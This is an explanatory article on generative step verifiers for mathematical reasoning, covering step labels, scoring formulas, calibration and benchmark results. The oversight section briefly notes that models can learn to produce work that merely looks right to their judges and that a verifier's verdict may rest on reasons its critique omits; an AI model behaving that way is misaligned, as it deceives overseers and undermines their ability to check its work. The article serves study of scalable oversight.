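# Generative step verifiers: models that write a critique before judging each reasoning step

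## What is a step verifier that writes a critique first?

A generative step verifier is a language model that checks the reasoning of another language model. It reads a worked solution, usually to a mathematics problem, and writes a critique of each step before judging the step correct or incorrect. Language models often make a mistake in the middle of a long argument and continue fluently from it, so a useful verifier has to check the reasoning as well as the final answer. Older step verifiers also check the reasoning, but they output only a number for each step, without an explanation.

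A small example comes from Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. The problem asks for the value of $0^{(5^{6431564})}$. The answer is 0, because zero multiplied by itself any positive number of times is still zero. The candidate solution runs as follows:

1. $5^{6431564}$ is a huge positive integer.
2. Any positive integer raised to the power 0 is 1, so the expression equals 1.
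3. The answer is 1.

The rule in step 2 is true, but it concerns a different expression. The solution has confused the base with the exponent.

An outcome check compares the final answer, 1, with the reference answer, 0, and rejects the solution. A few lines of code can do this if the answer is already known, but the result doesn't show where the argument failed. A step classifier outputs a score for each step, perhaps 0.98, 0.07 and 0.04 (invented figures). These scores show where the error is, but not what is wrong with step 2. The model in the example, a small open one from Alibaba's Qwen family, wrote a critique. It labelled step 1 correct. For step 2, it wrote that the rule was valid but that "the expression here is 0 raised to a large positive power". It labelled that step wrong, and step 3 as well, since step 3 only repeats the result.

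### Solvers, labels and verifiers

The *solver*, also called the policy model or generator, is the model that produces the solutions. It writes its intermediate reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, as text before the answer, and the verifier checks the steps in this text. A critique is also a chain of thought, written about the solver's solution.

An *outcome label* records whether the final answer, or the solution as a whole, is correct, while a *process label* records whether one particular step is correct. The two can disagree because a solver can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They trained one model only on whether its final answers were right and another to imitate solutions written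 by people. The models had similar rates of wrong answers, 23.5% and 22.3%. But among the problems with right answers, annotators found a faulty step in 19.8% of the first model's solutions and 11.4% of the second's. The annotators disagreed enough that the ranges around these figures overlap, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

A *step verifier*, or process reward model (PRM), judges each reasoning step. A *step classifier* is a step verifier that writes no reasoning of its own. Some developers build one by replacing the part of a language model that produces text with a small layer that produces a score. Others keep the text output and train the model to emit a single label after each step. Both kinds do all their checking in one pass through the network.

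Anyone can get written critiques without training a verifier, by asking a general model to check the solution. A model used this way is called a *prompted judge*, or LLM-as-a-judge, like the Qwen model in the zero-power example. Prompted judges are erratic. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing a few words of the instruction could move a judge's score by three or four points out of 100, and that some judges tried to solve the problem themselves, or repeated their reasoning until they reached the output limit without giving a verdict. The usual remedy is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the trainer supplies example inputs with the desired outputs and adjusts the model's weights to make each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of those outputs more probable. For a generative step verifier, the desired output is a critique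 followed by a verdict.

Verifiers are useful mainly for selection. In *best-of-N*, the solver writes N solutions and the verifier picks one. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Let's Verify Step by Step* on recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question. Selection by a step classifier gave the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a verifier trained on outcome labels and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. In *guided search*, the verifier chooses which partial solutions the solver should extend. Uesato and colleagues used an early form of guided search to generate training data, sampling 96 candidates for the next step, keeping the best-scoring one and continuing from there. In their tests, selecting step by step at test time did slightly worse than ranking finished solutions.

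### Why step labels cost so much

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI needed many process labels to train their classifier, and the dataset they released, PRM800K, became the standard source. It holds about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, all from MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were correct but made no progress. The researchers gave them the correct final answer but no reference solution, to avoid biasing them towards one method.

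Labelling was expensive because labellers had to follow the mathematics line by line, which not everyone can do. Candidates first labelled 30 test problems, and OpenAI admitted only those who agreed with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. It then slipped more test problems into the work and removed labellers whose quality fell. For most of the project, labellers stopped at the first step they marked negative, which saved effort on solutions that had already failed.

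The team also made better use of the labellers' time by choosing which solutions to show them. It looked for solutions that the current verifier rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the verifier had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. After every round it retrained the verifier and searched again. In a smaller simulation, with a large model standing in for the human labellers, this selection made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing solutions at random. It also affected the makeup of PRM800K, where only about 14% of the solutions end in a correct answer. All the solutions in the dataset came from a single solver.

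Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, proposed to do without the labellers. Their method takes a solution up to a given step, has a model complete it N times, and counts how many completions reach the known answer. The resulting *Monte Carlo label* is

$$y = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(a_j = a^*),$$

where $a_j$ is the answer of the $j$-th completion, $a^*$ is the reference answer, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when they match and 0 otherwise. That is the soft version. The hard version labels a step correct if even one completion succeeds. With N set to 8, the team labelled around 440,000 solutions without a single annotator. The saving in wages becomes a bill for computation, sometimes a large one: Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, used between 32 and 128 completions for each step, with the most on the hardest problems.

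A deeper difficulty is that the label measures the chance of later success, not whether the step is correct. Suppose that one of eight completions of the zero-power solution, starting from the false claim that the expression equals 1, corrected the mistake and finished with 0. The hard label would then mark step 2 as correct. Conversely, a correct step in a hard problem sometimes gets a bad label because no completion reaches the right answer.

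*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares step classifiers trained on labels from different sources. They were tested on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step. The classifier trained on Monte Carlo labels for 860,000 samples scored 40.1. Training on a prompted judge's labels for the same samples gave 46.5, and training on about 264,000 human-labelled samples from PRM800K gave 56.5. The comparison between Monte Carlo and judge labels is cleaner because only the labels differed, whereas PRM800K also contains different solutions. The classifier trained on Monte Carlo labels scored highest of the three on easy grade-school problems, but its score fell sharply on olympiad problems. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes label-making as a trade-off between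 fidelity and scale, with many recent projects mixing human and automatic labels to get some of each.

### Why overseers want critiques

The idea of training models to write criticism came from a worry about human supervision, not from the shortage of step labels. Developers train many models on people's judgements of their outputs, which works only if people can tell good outputs from bad ones. Once the outputs become too long or technical for that, a model can learn to produce work that merely looks right to its judges. Researchers call this problem *scalable oversight*.

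In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested whether critiques written by a model help people find flaws in summaries. They reasoned that checking a criticism is easier than finding the fault unaided, just as a bug in a program is easier to confirm once someone has pointed to the line. They fine-tuned models to summarise passages and to criticise summaries. People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't, and the gain held for summaries that other people had written to mislead.

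An overseer who sees only a score of 0.07 beside step 2 can trust it or ignore it, but has no reasoning to check. The objection that the base is 0 and the exponent is positive takes a few seconds to confirm, and if it were wrong, the overseer could reject it and say why. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes people checking critiques of computer code in this way. Contractors took a median of about fifty minutes to review a piece of code. Some started from a critique written by a model called CriticGPT, and they commonly kept some of its comments and deleted others. Deleting comments was useful because the model sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer invented ones.

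The worry has grown as solvers have improved. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that direct human evaluation becomes more expensive as reasoning traces get longer, and that on tasks near or beyond expert level, evaluators may need a model's help to find the errors at all.

Saunders and colleagues also compared how well their models could tell flawed answers from sound ones with how well they could describe the flaws. They found no clear sign that the ability to describe flaws was catching up as models got larger. A model's verdict may therefore depend on information that doesn't appear in its critique.

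### How the critique reached the individual step

By early 2024, some models criticised whole answers for human readers, while step classifiers scored mathematical reasoning for machines to use. In August 2024, two groups introduced models that both wrote a critique and gave a score, although these still judged complete responses. One group's paper, *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024), dealt with reward models, which score a chatbot's responses so that training can favour the better ones. Its models wrote a critique first, then scored the response taking the critique into account. On RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two responses, they were more accurate than ordinary reward models built on the same base models, by 4.65 percentage points with 8 billion parameters and 5.84 points with 70 billion.

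In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) did the same for mathematics, fine-tuning a model to write out its checks before judging whether a solution was correct. In one example, a customer replaces cable television with streaming services. Two of the services cost $10 each, with 20% off for the pair. The solution uses $10 as the total for both and gets a discounted price of $8, when it should be $16. A classifier gave this solution a 0.999 probability of being correct. The generative verifier computed the right price in its critique, and its score, averaged over many critiques, was 0.0015. The gap was smaller on a harder algebra problem with an arithmetic slip, where the classifier's score was 0.827 and the generative verifier's was 0.438, only just on the correct side of 0.5. When used to select among candidate solutions on GSM8K, the generative verifier raised the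 share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4%.

The step-level versions followed in 2025. Khalifa and colleagues built ThinkPRM, which writes one long critique covering every step and gives a verdict on each as it goes. Zhao and colleagues built GenPRM, which also writes and runs short programs to test a step before judging it. Both teams fine-tuned models that already reasoned at length, using critiques written by another model.

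Proponents give three reasons for the design. The first is that it should need fewer labels, because a model that can already reason about mathematics should need only a modest number of examples to learn to check it. ThinkPRM used about 8,000 process labels, roughly 1% of PRM800K. However, humans still produced those labels, and a larger model wrote the critiques, so some of the work has shifted to that model.

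Generative verifiers could also become more accurate with more computation. A step classifier does a fixed amount of work on a given solution, while a generative verifier can write several critiques and combine their verdicts (*parallel scaling*) or extend a single critique by checking again (*sequential scaling*). It is less clear that this is the best use of the computation, since the solver could use it to generate more solutions instead.

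The promised benefit that matters most to overseers is readable reasons, but Khalifa and colleagues did not check whether the reasoning in their synthetic training critiques was true. They kept a critique if its verdicts matched the human labels and it was in the right format and not too long. They acknowledge that some spurious critiques may have got through.

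## How does a written critique become a score?

Choosing among solutions requires a numerical score, but a critique is text. At each position in the text, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then draws one token according to those probabilities. A verifier's score is usually the probability of one particular token at the position where the verdict belongs.

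The simplest case has no critique in it. The verifier reads a solution up to some step and has to answer Yes or No. Zhao and colleagues, who built GenPRM, define the score of step $t$ as

$$r_t = P(\text{Yes} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

$P$ is the probability that the verifier assigns to the token Yes, and the bar means "given". The symbols after the bar come from reinforcement learning, where a system in some state takes an action. The state $s_t$ is the problem plus all the steps before step $t$, and the action $a_t$ is step $t$. At step 2 of the zero-power problem, $s_t$ contains the problem and the remark that $5^{6431564}$ is a huge positive integer, and $a_t$ is the false claim that the expression equals 1.

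GenPRM writes a critique, or rationale, before it answers:

$$r_t = P(\text{Yes} \mid s_t, a_t, v_{1:t-1}, v_t), \qquad v_t \sim P(\,\cdot \mid s_t, a_t, v_{1:t-1}).$$

$v_t$ is the critique of step $t$, and $v_{1:t-1}$ are the critiques of the earlier steps. The sign $\sim$ means that the verifier samples the critique from its own distribution over possible texts, which the dot represents. The same model first writes $v_t$, then assigns a probability to Yes given that text and everything before it. When GenPRM also runs code, the program's output is added to the text before the verdict. The formula doesn't require the critique to be true. The critique affects the score only by changing the probability that the next token is Yes.

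### How much of the solution the verifier reads

GenPRM critiques a solution one step at a time, keeping its earlier critiques in context, while ThinkPRM writes a single critique of all the steps it receives. To generate ThinkPRM's training critiques, Khalifa and colleagues prompted a model to comment on and label each step, stopping after the first wrong one. If the solution was unfinished, the model was instructed to critique only the steps provided. These critiques averaged about 1,000 tokens, for partial or complete solutions of nine or ten steps.

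*STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao et al., 2025) calls the verifier separately for each new piece of the solution. The prompt contains the problem, the reasoning so far and the new piece, but not the verifier's earlier critiques. The verifier is instructed to write an analysis followed by "Positive" or "Negative". A bad critique of step 2 therefore can't affect the critique of step 3, as it can in GenPRM, but the verifier also can't build on its earlier analysis.

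The verifier writes one critique per piece of a solution, so it matters how the solution is split. Many developers split at blank lines, which often separates a sentence from the equation it introduces. Xiong and colleagues instead trained the solver to divide its own reasoning into self-contained chunks. For their smaller solver, this cut the average solution from 9.6 pieces to 6.0. Solvers that reason at length before answering are harder to handle, because splitting their output at blank lines usually gives more than 150 pieces of about 30 tokens each.

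All three designs can work while a solution is still being written, because none of them needs to see what comes after the step they are judging. StepWiser suits this best. The solver writes a chunk and the verifier judges it. If the verifier rejects the chunk, the software discards it and the solver tries again, up to five times. ThinkPRM can also guide a search, but it has to check the whole partial solution each time.

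A later design gives up some of this convenience to look ahead. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) argue that some steps make sense only in hindsight. A solver may try an approach that looks wrong, notice a problem and use it to find the right method. A verifier that sees only the text so far could mark that attempt as the first error. GPRM therefore also reads the later steps, along with its own earlier verdicts, which the software writes back into the input as a label after each step. The critique covers whether the step fits what came before, whether later steps make reasonable use of it, whether it still serves the original problem, and whether it is valid in itself.

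After supervised fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter version scored 72.3 on ProcessBench with the full input, 61.1 without the earlier verdicts, 56.3 without the later steps and 57.0 without either. On this test, the earlier verdicts helped only when the later steps were also included. On PRMBench, another test of step verifiers, removing the later steps lowered the score by only 1.3 points, and removing the earlier verdicts lowered it by 3.1.

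In the second stage of GPRM's training, the verifier may have learned to treat a wrong final answer as evidence against the steps before it. Some solutions stopped at an error, so the team had a model continue them and kept only the continuations that ended in a wrong answer. This shortcut would help on many solutions but fail on those that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, which are among the cases where a step verifier is most needed.

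GPRM can still guide a search, but it needs later steps as input. If the solver proposes eight possible next steps, the solver must extend each into a complete solution before GPRM can score them. This raised the token count by 72%, from about 152,000 to 262,000 per problem, while the average score on six mathematics tests rose from 48.6 to 55.0. In best-of-N, the solutions are already complete, so verification added only 16% to the token count.

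### Reading off the number

The simplest way to get a score is to search the critique for its verdict and record 1 or 0, as StepWiser and GPRM do. This works even with commercial models whose token probabilities aren't available, but it discards any doubt expressed in the critique. In one failure that Khalifa and colleagues report, a prompted judge called part of a geometry solution "hand-wavy" and doubted the argument for a 45-degree angle. It still answered yes, "but with some reservations", and parsing would record only the yes.

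Reading the probability of the verdict token can preserve some of that doubt. Since a model always gives a little probability to irrelevant tokens, developers often divide by the total for the two verdict words. ThinkPRM uses this ratio in an unusual way. When the critique ends, or reaches 8,192 tokens, the software adds the question "Is the solution correct?" and computes

$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

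for the next token. The score is a judgment of the whole solution, or of the whole prefix if the solution is unfinished. It isn't a sum or an average of step scores, although the verifier has just labelled the steps one by one. The formula doesn't even force it to agree with those labels. A critique could mark step 4 wrong and still give a high probability to yes, though the training examples discourage this because the final answer in them follows from the step labels.

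Verifiers that score each step separately need a rule for combining the scores. Khalifa and colleagues trained a classifier for comparison and used its score for the last step as the score for the whole solution. Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, multiply the step probabilities together. This penalises longer solutions. If every step scores 0.95, a ten-step solution scores 0.60 and a twenty-step solution scores 0.36. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), which deals with translating problems into formal logic, compares five combination rules for verifiers with a scoring layer. Even with the best rule, these verifiers performed far worse than a generative verifier that gives a single overall score, although the two kinds of verifier differed in more than the rule.

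Because the critique is a random sample, a second run can produce a different critique and a different score. Zhao and colleagues deal with this by sampling $N$ critiques and averaging:

$$\bar r_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(\text{Yes} \mid s_t, a_t, v^{i}_{1:t-1}, v^{i}_t),$$

where the superscript $i$ marks the $i$-th run. If they need a yes-or-no label, they cut at 0.5. They call this majority voting, but an average and a vote can disagree. Suppose a verifier writes five critiques of step 2 in the zero-power problem. Three of them recite the rule about the power 0 and accept the step, and two notice that the 0 is the base. The table gives two invented sets of probabilities for Yes.

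| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Votes for Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant critiques | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 3 of 5 |
| Committed critiques | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 3 of 5 |

Majority voting accepts the false step in both rows. Averaging rejects it in the first row because the three Yes votes were weak. In the second row the mean is 0.59, almost equal to the share of Yes votes, so averaging adds almost no information to the vote count. When five critiques all end in near-certain verdicts, they can produce only about six distinguishable scores, one for each possible number of Yes votes.

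### Why the scores bunch near 0 and 1

Real verifiers often resemble the second row. Khalifa and colleagues list the clustering of ThinkPRM's scores near the extremes as one of its limitations. This happens because the critique has usually declared the step right or wrong before the model reaches the verdict, so a verdict that contradicted it would be very improbable. The verifier may have been close to writing the opposite critique, but the probability of the verdict token doesn't show this.

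*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares how widely prompted judges spread their probability over the possible grades for chatbot responses, with and without writing a short explanation first. When GPT-4o graded single responses on RewardBench, the standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.103 without the explanation and 0.039 with it. The spread shrank in all twelve comparisons, which covered two models. When the score was the probability-weighted average grade, judges were more accurate without the explanation in 30 of 40 cases. This result may not hold in mathematics, where writing out a check can expose an error. Each judge also wrote only one explanation, so the study didn't test whether averaging over several would restore the lost spread.

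Bunching of scores near 0 and 1 is most harmful when the scores are used to pick a single solution. If five of eight solutions score above 0.99, the choice among them depends on differences in the third or fourth decimal place, which may reflect wording more than correctness. Bunching is less harmful in the weighted vote that Khalifa and colleagues used in most of their best-of-N tests, which adds up the scores of all the solutions that reached each final answer. When scores are near 0 and 1, this amounts to counting the solutions that the verifier accepts.

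### Attempts at a more informative score

Some of the crowding is only a matter of scale. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a paper on the memory of AI agents, replaces the yes/no ratio with the log-odds, $\log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$. This keeps the ranking the same but separates near-ties, so 0.9999 and 0.99999 become roughly 9.2 and 11.5. The method works only if the model gives a usable difference. A verifier built on a Qwen model gave graded scores, but with Google's Gemma, 84% to 99% of the scores sat at the limit of what the software could measure, even though it looked at the 100 most probable tokens.

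Another approach asks for a grade on a longer scale and averages all the grades, weighted by their probabilities. *TrustJudge* (2025) explains that keeping only the most probable grade can give the same score to very different sets of probabilities. If a judge puts 60% on grade 4, the score is 4 whether the other 40% is on grade 5 or grade 1, but the average is 4.4 in the first case and 2.8 in the second. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to AI agents doing command-line tasks. Judges that gave a single grade tied on 27% of comparisons. Scoring with up to twenty grade tokens raised the share of pairs in which the successful attempt scored higher from 73.1% to 77.5%. The finer scale only reduces rounding and gives the model no new information about the attempts.

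The score can also be computed without using the verdict token. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) has one model write an evaluation with a grade, then passes the text to a second model. The score comes from the second model's internal activations just before the written grade.

None of these methods recovers the doubt that disappears when a verifier settles on one critique. For that, it has to write several. Ye and colleagues asked a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model to critique each step ten times, averaged the probabilities of the two verdicts, and computed the entropy of the result:

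$$H = -\,p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the average probability that the step contains an error. Entropy is zero when $p$ is 0 or 1 and highest when $p$ is 0.5. The committed critiques in the table have almost no entropy individually, but their average of 0.59 is close to the maximum. The measure can thus pick up disagreement between critiques that all sound certain.

The test measured whether high entropy predicted the verifier's mistakes on 1,152 steps from PRM800K, 129 of which were wrong. Entropy scored 0.680 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best alternative, which measured how much the critiques differed in meaning, scored 0.661, a gap within the variation between runs. Setting aside the most uncertain steps improved the verdicts on the rest. Counting the ten verdicts and ignoring their probabilities did worse, so the token probabilities still held some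 information after the critique. But disagreement between critiques predicted mistakes almost as well as total uncertainty did, which fits the view that most of the uncertainty comes from which critique the model happens to write.

A verifier's scores can rank solutions well and still be misleading as probabilities. Researchers call a verifier *calibrated* if about 80% of the solutions it scores at 0.8 are correct, and likewise at other levels. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts scores into bands and averages the gap between the mean score and the share correct in each band. This measure isn't enough on its own, because a verifier that gave every solution the overall success rate would have an error of zero but couldn't help choose between solutions.

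*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) calibrates step verifiers by fine-tuning them to bring their scores closer to the success rate of several completions from the same point. Like a Monte Carlo label, a score calibrated this way measures the chance of later success.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, use labels of correctness instead, and drop the critique. Their model, built at the company FuturixAI, reads a solution once and outputs a probability through a specially trained layer. They average over the order of the answer options, then correct the result with

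$$r = \sigma\big(a \cdot \operatorname{logit}(p) + b\big),$$

where $p$ is the raw probability, logit turns it into log-odds and $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability. They fitted the two numbers $a$ and $b$ on 1,024 labelled solutions. On solutions that a small solver wrote during training, the calibration error was 0.074. Reading the answer-token probabilities of the same underlying model gave 0.141, with the same kind of correction, so the trained layer must account for much of the difference. The correction itself can't improve a ranking, because with a positive $a$ it stretches or squeezes the scores without changing their order. Nor did the calibration fully survive a change of problems: on those the solver mostly failed, the average score was 0.28 when only 17% of the solutions were correct.

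## How are these verifiers tested, and what do the scores mean?

Developers usually test a step verifier by asking it to find a mistake whose position is known. In *ProcessBench* (2024), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba assembled 3,400 worked solutions and had people with doctoral-level training in mathematics mark the first wrong step in each, if there was one. The verifier must identify that step or report that the solution has no errors.

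One of the problems asks for the whole number $n$ between 0 and 180 for which $\cos n^\circ = \cos 568^\circ$. The solver correctly subtracts 360 to get 208. In its third step, it assumes that $\cos\theta = \cos(180^\circ - \theta)$, which is false because the two sides have opposite signs. This leads it to answer 28 instead of 152. A verifier gets credit only for naming the third step, not for naming the fourth or for rejecting the solution without locating the error. Later mistakes don't count because it is debatable whether a step is wrong when it follows correctly from a false value.

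The problems come from four sources of increasing difficulty. GSM8K supplies 400 solutions, and MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH supply 1,000 each, the last two at olympiad level. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Half the solutions in each subset reach the right final answer, but 3.5% of these in GSM8K, 18.8% in MATH, 32.2% in OlympiadBench and 51.8% in Omni-MATH still contain a wrong step. Checking only final answers would therefore accept more flawed solutions than sound ones in Omni-MATH.

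The olympiad problems were hard even for the annotators, so the team gave the annotators reference solutions, which the verifiers don't get. Three annotators labelled each solution. If they disagreed, the team added up to two more, and discarded the solution if no three agreed. This removed about 30% of the solutions, probably including many whose errors are hardest to locate, so verifiers may do worse on unfiltered work. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that were kept, the first three annotators had agreed on only 47.8%. Zheng and colleagues warn that some labels may still be wrong, so a gap of a point or two between scores may not mean much.

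### One score from two accuracies

The ProcessBench score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b},$$

where $a$ is the percentage of flawed solutions in which the verifier names the right step, and $b$ is the percentage of sound solutions that it accepts. A verifier that accepts 90% of the sound solutions and finds the error in 40% of the flawed ones scores $2 \times 40 \times 90 / 130 = 55.4$. The ordinary average would be 65. A verifier that approves everything has $b = 100$ and $a = 0$, so it scores 0, where the ordinary average would give it 50.

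Some real models come close to this extreme. On Omni-MATH, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B accepted 98.3% of the sound solutions but located only 0.9% of the errors, for a score of 1.8. Llama-3.1-8B erred in the opposite direction, locating 32.0% of the errors but accepting only 0.8% of the sound solutions, for a score of 1.6. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports an arithmetic mean alongside F1, and the two differ greatly for lenient models. On Omni-MATH, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B has an arithmetic mean of 55.6 but an F1 of 27.3.

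An F1 score doesn't show whether a verifier tends to miss errors or reject sound solutions. On OlympiadBench, two prompted judges, QwQ-32B-Preview and Qwen2.5-72B, had F1 scores of 57.8 and 54.6. QwQ found the error in 61.4% of the flawed solutions but failed to accept nearly half of the sound ones. Qwen2.5-72B found 38.7% of the errors and accepted 92.6% of the sound solutions. Someone using a verifier to flag work for human review might prefer QwQ, while someone who needs to avoid false alarms would prefer Qwen2.5-72B.

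Scores also depend on how many critiques the tester samples. Zheng and colleagues took a majority vote over eight critiques from each open model, and QwQ averaged 71.5 across the four subsets. It averaged about 49 with a single critique, generated by always choosing the most probable token.

### Two sets of scores for ThinkPRM

Published scores for the 14-billion-parameter version of ThinkPRM differ by more than 30 points. Khalifa and colleagues report an F1 of 87.3 on OlympiadBench and 85.7 on Omni-MATH. Fan and colleagues list 53.9 and 52.9 on the same benchmarks, using the official ProcessBench score.

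The first pair almost certainly measures an easier task, telling a sound solution from a flawed one. Khalifa and colleagues tested prompted judges with three instructions, one of which asked for a critique and then a single yes or no on the whole solution. With that instruction, the model that ThinkPRM-14B started from scored 72.8 and 67.8, the same figures that they compare with ThinkPRM's. The judge's scores are therefore for whole-solution verdicts. Khalifa and colleagues don't state that ThinkPRM's are too, but they present both in one comparison with the same random baselines, 39.1 and 32.7.

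Those baselines are far too high for finding the first error. The solutions in these subsets average eight or nine steps, so a random choice among the steps and "no error" would score around 10. The baselines do fit a coin flip between yes and no if F1 has its more common meaning, the harmonic mean of precision (here, the share of accepted solutions that are sound) and recall (the share of sound solutions that the verifier accepts). On OlympiadBench, 339 of the 1,000 solutions are sound, so a coin flip has a precision of 33.9% and a recall of 50%, and scores 40.4. On Omni-MATH it scores 32.5. On this measure, a verifier that approved everything would score about 51 on OlympiadBench and 39 on Omni-MATH, instead of 0.

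The software that Khalifa and colleagues released can compute either kind of result. The two pairs of numbers can both be correct, because a verifier can reject a flawed solution while blaming the wrong step. Readers can compare the 87.3 score with the other scores in the ThinkPRM paper, but not with official ProcessBench scores such as those below.

### Scores in late 2026

Fan and colleagues recently compared verifiers, scoring each on how well it locates the first error. Their own method, TIPS, trains a verifier by reinforcement learning on outcome labels alone.

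| Verifier | Kind | GSM8K | MATH | Olympiad-Bench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | prompted judge | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| TIPS, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | generative | 89.5 | 87.7 | 83.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | prompted judge | 89.8 | 84.6 | 74.1 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| Claude-4.7-Opus | prompted judge | 85.3 | 82.9 | 75.7 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | step classifier | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
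| TIPS, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | generative | 84.6 | 82.6 | 74.5 | 69.0 | 77.7 |
| GenPRM-32B | generative | 83.1 | 81.7 | 72.8 | 72.8 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | prompted judge | 52.1 | 70.1 | 59.5 | 59.4 | 60.3 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | generative | 65.3 | 64.0 | 53.9 | 52.9 | 59.1 |

The best of the trained verifiers has 4 billion parameters, and it beats the much larger GPT and Claude models that Fan and colleagues prompted as judges. Its advantage comes from the harder problems. GPT-5.4-Instruct does slightly better on GSM8K but is 10.9 points behind on Omni-MATH. However, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a larger open model, also scored high without any verifier training, averaging 80.3 as a prompted judge.

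The top row, for OpenAI's o1-mini, is the oldest result. Its four scores are identical to those Zheng and colleagues published in December 2024, so Fan and colleagues probably copied them instead of running the model again. The table covers only the models Fan and colleagues chose, so it isn't a ranking of everything available in late 2026.

### Which kinds of error a verifier misses

ProcessBench records where the first mistake is but not what kind it is. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) separates mistakes by type. It uses correct solutions from PRM800K, most of which GPT-4o rewrote to contain a chosen type of error. The test has 6,216 cases and 83,456 step labels, and the verifier has to judge every step, including those after the first error. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and approved more than 92% of the changes.

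There are nine categories. The mistake in the zero-power problem would fall under *domain consistency*, which covers rules that are valid elsewhere but not in the case at hand. Other categories cover steps that contradict another step, omit a necessary condition, or confidently state something false. Two cover redundant or circular reasoning. The ninth contains only correct solutions and tests whether the verifier accepts different routes to the same answer.

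The overall result, PRMScore, is a weighted sum of two F1 scores, one for recognising correct steps and one for wrong steps. Random guessing scores 50. In early 2025, people scored 83.8 and the best models 68.8. The breakdown by error type is more useful than the total. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the step classifier in the table above, scored 73.7 on steps that contradict established facts but only 50.4 on redundant ones. The low score is partly due to how the benchmark defines errors, because a redundant step can be true, and a classifier trained to find false steps is right to accept it.

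PRMBench also showed how lenient many step classifiers were. ReasonEval-7B recognised 95.5% of the correct steps and only 21.2% of the wrong ones, yet its PRMScore was about 60. The harmonic mean of those two accuracies, which is the formula ProcessBench uses, would be 34.7, so PRMScore penalises leniency less. GPT-4o inserted the errors in PRMBench, and they may be easier or harder to spot than those in ProcessBench, which solvers made on their own.

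### Why a high score may not pick better answers

Finding errors more accurately doesn't always help much with choosing among solutions. TIPS training raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2. Fan and colleagues also had the model choose among eight solutions, written by a 7-billion-parameter solver, to each problem in five mathematics tests. The same training raised accuracy on this task only from 72.8% to 73.3%, although a perfect selector would have reached 78.1%. Taking the most common answer gave 67.8%, so the model had already achieved about half of the possible gain over that baseline before this training.

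A verifier's results on ProcessBench and best-of-N can differ, partly because best-of-N doesn't require it to locate the error. If it rejects a flawed solution for the wrong step, the selection is just as good. The tests also treat solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step differently. ProcessBench gives credit for catching the step, but in best-of-N, rejecting the solution can mean losing the only right answer among the candidates.

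Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, but ProcessBench requires a yes or no for each step, so the tester has to choose a cutoff for a step classifier. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) takes the first step that scores below 0.5 as the predicted error. Suppose a classifier gives 0.9 to every correct step and 0.6 to every wrong one. It separates them perfectly and would be excellent for best-of-N selection, but with this cutoff it would never report an error and its F1 would be 0. Zheng and colleagues chose the cutoff for two classifiers based on their GSM8K results. A separate cutoff for OlympiadBench would have raised one classifier's score on that subset from 22.9 to 27.1.

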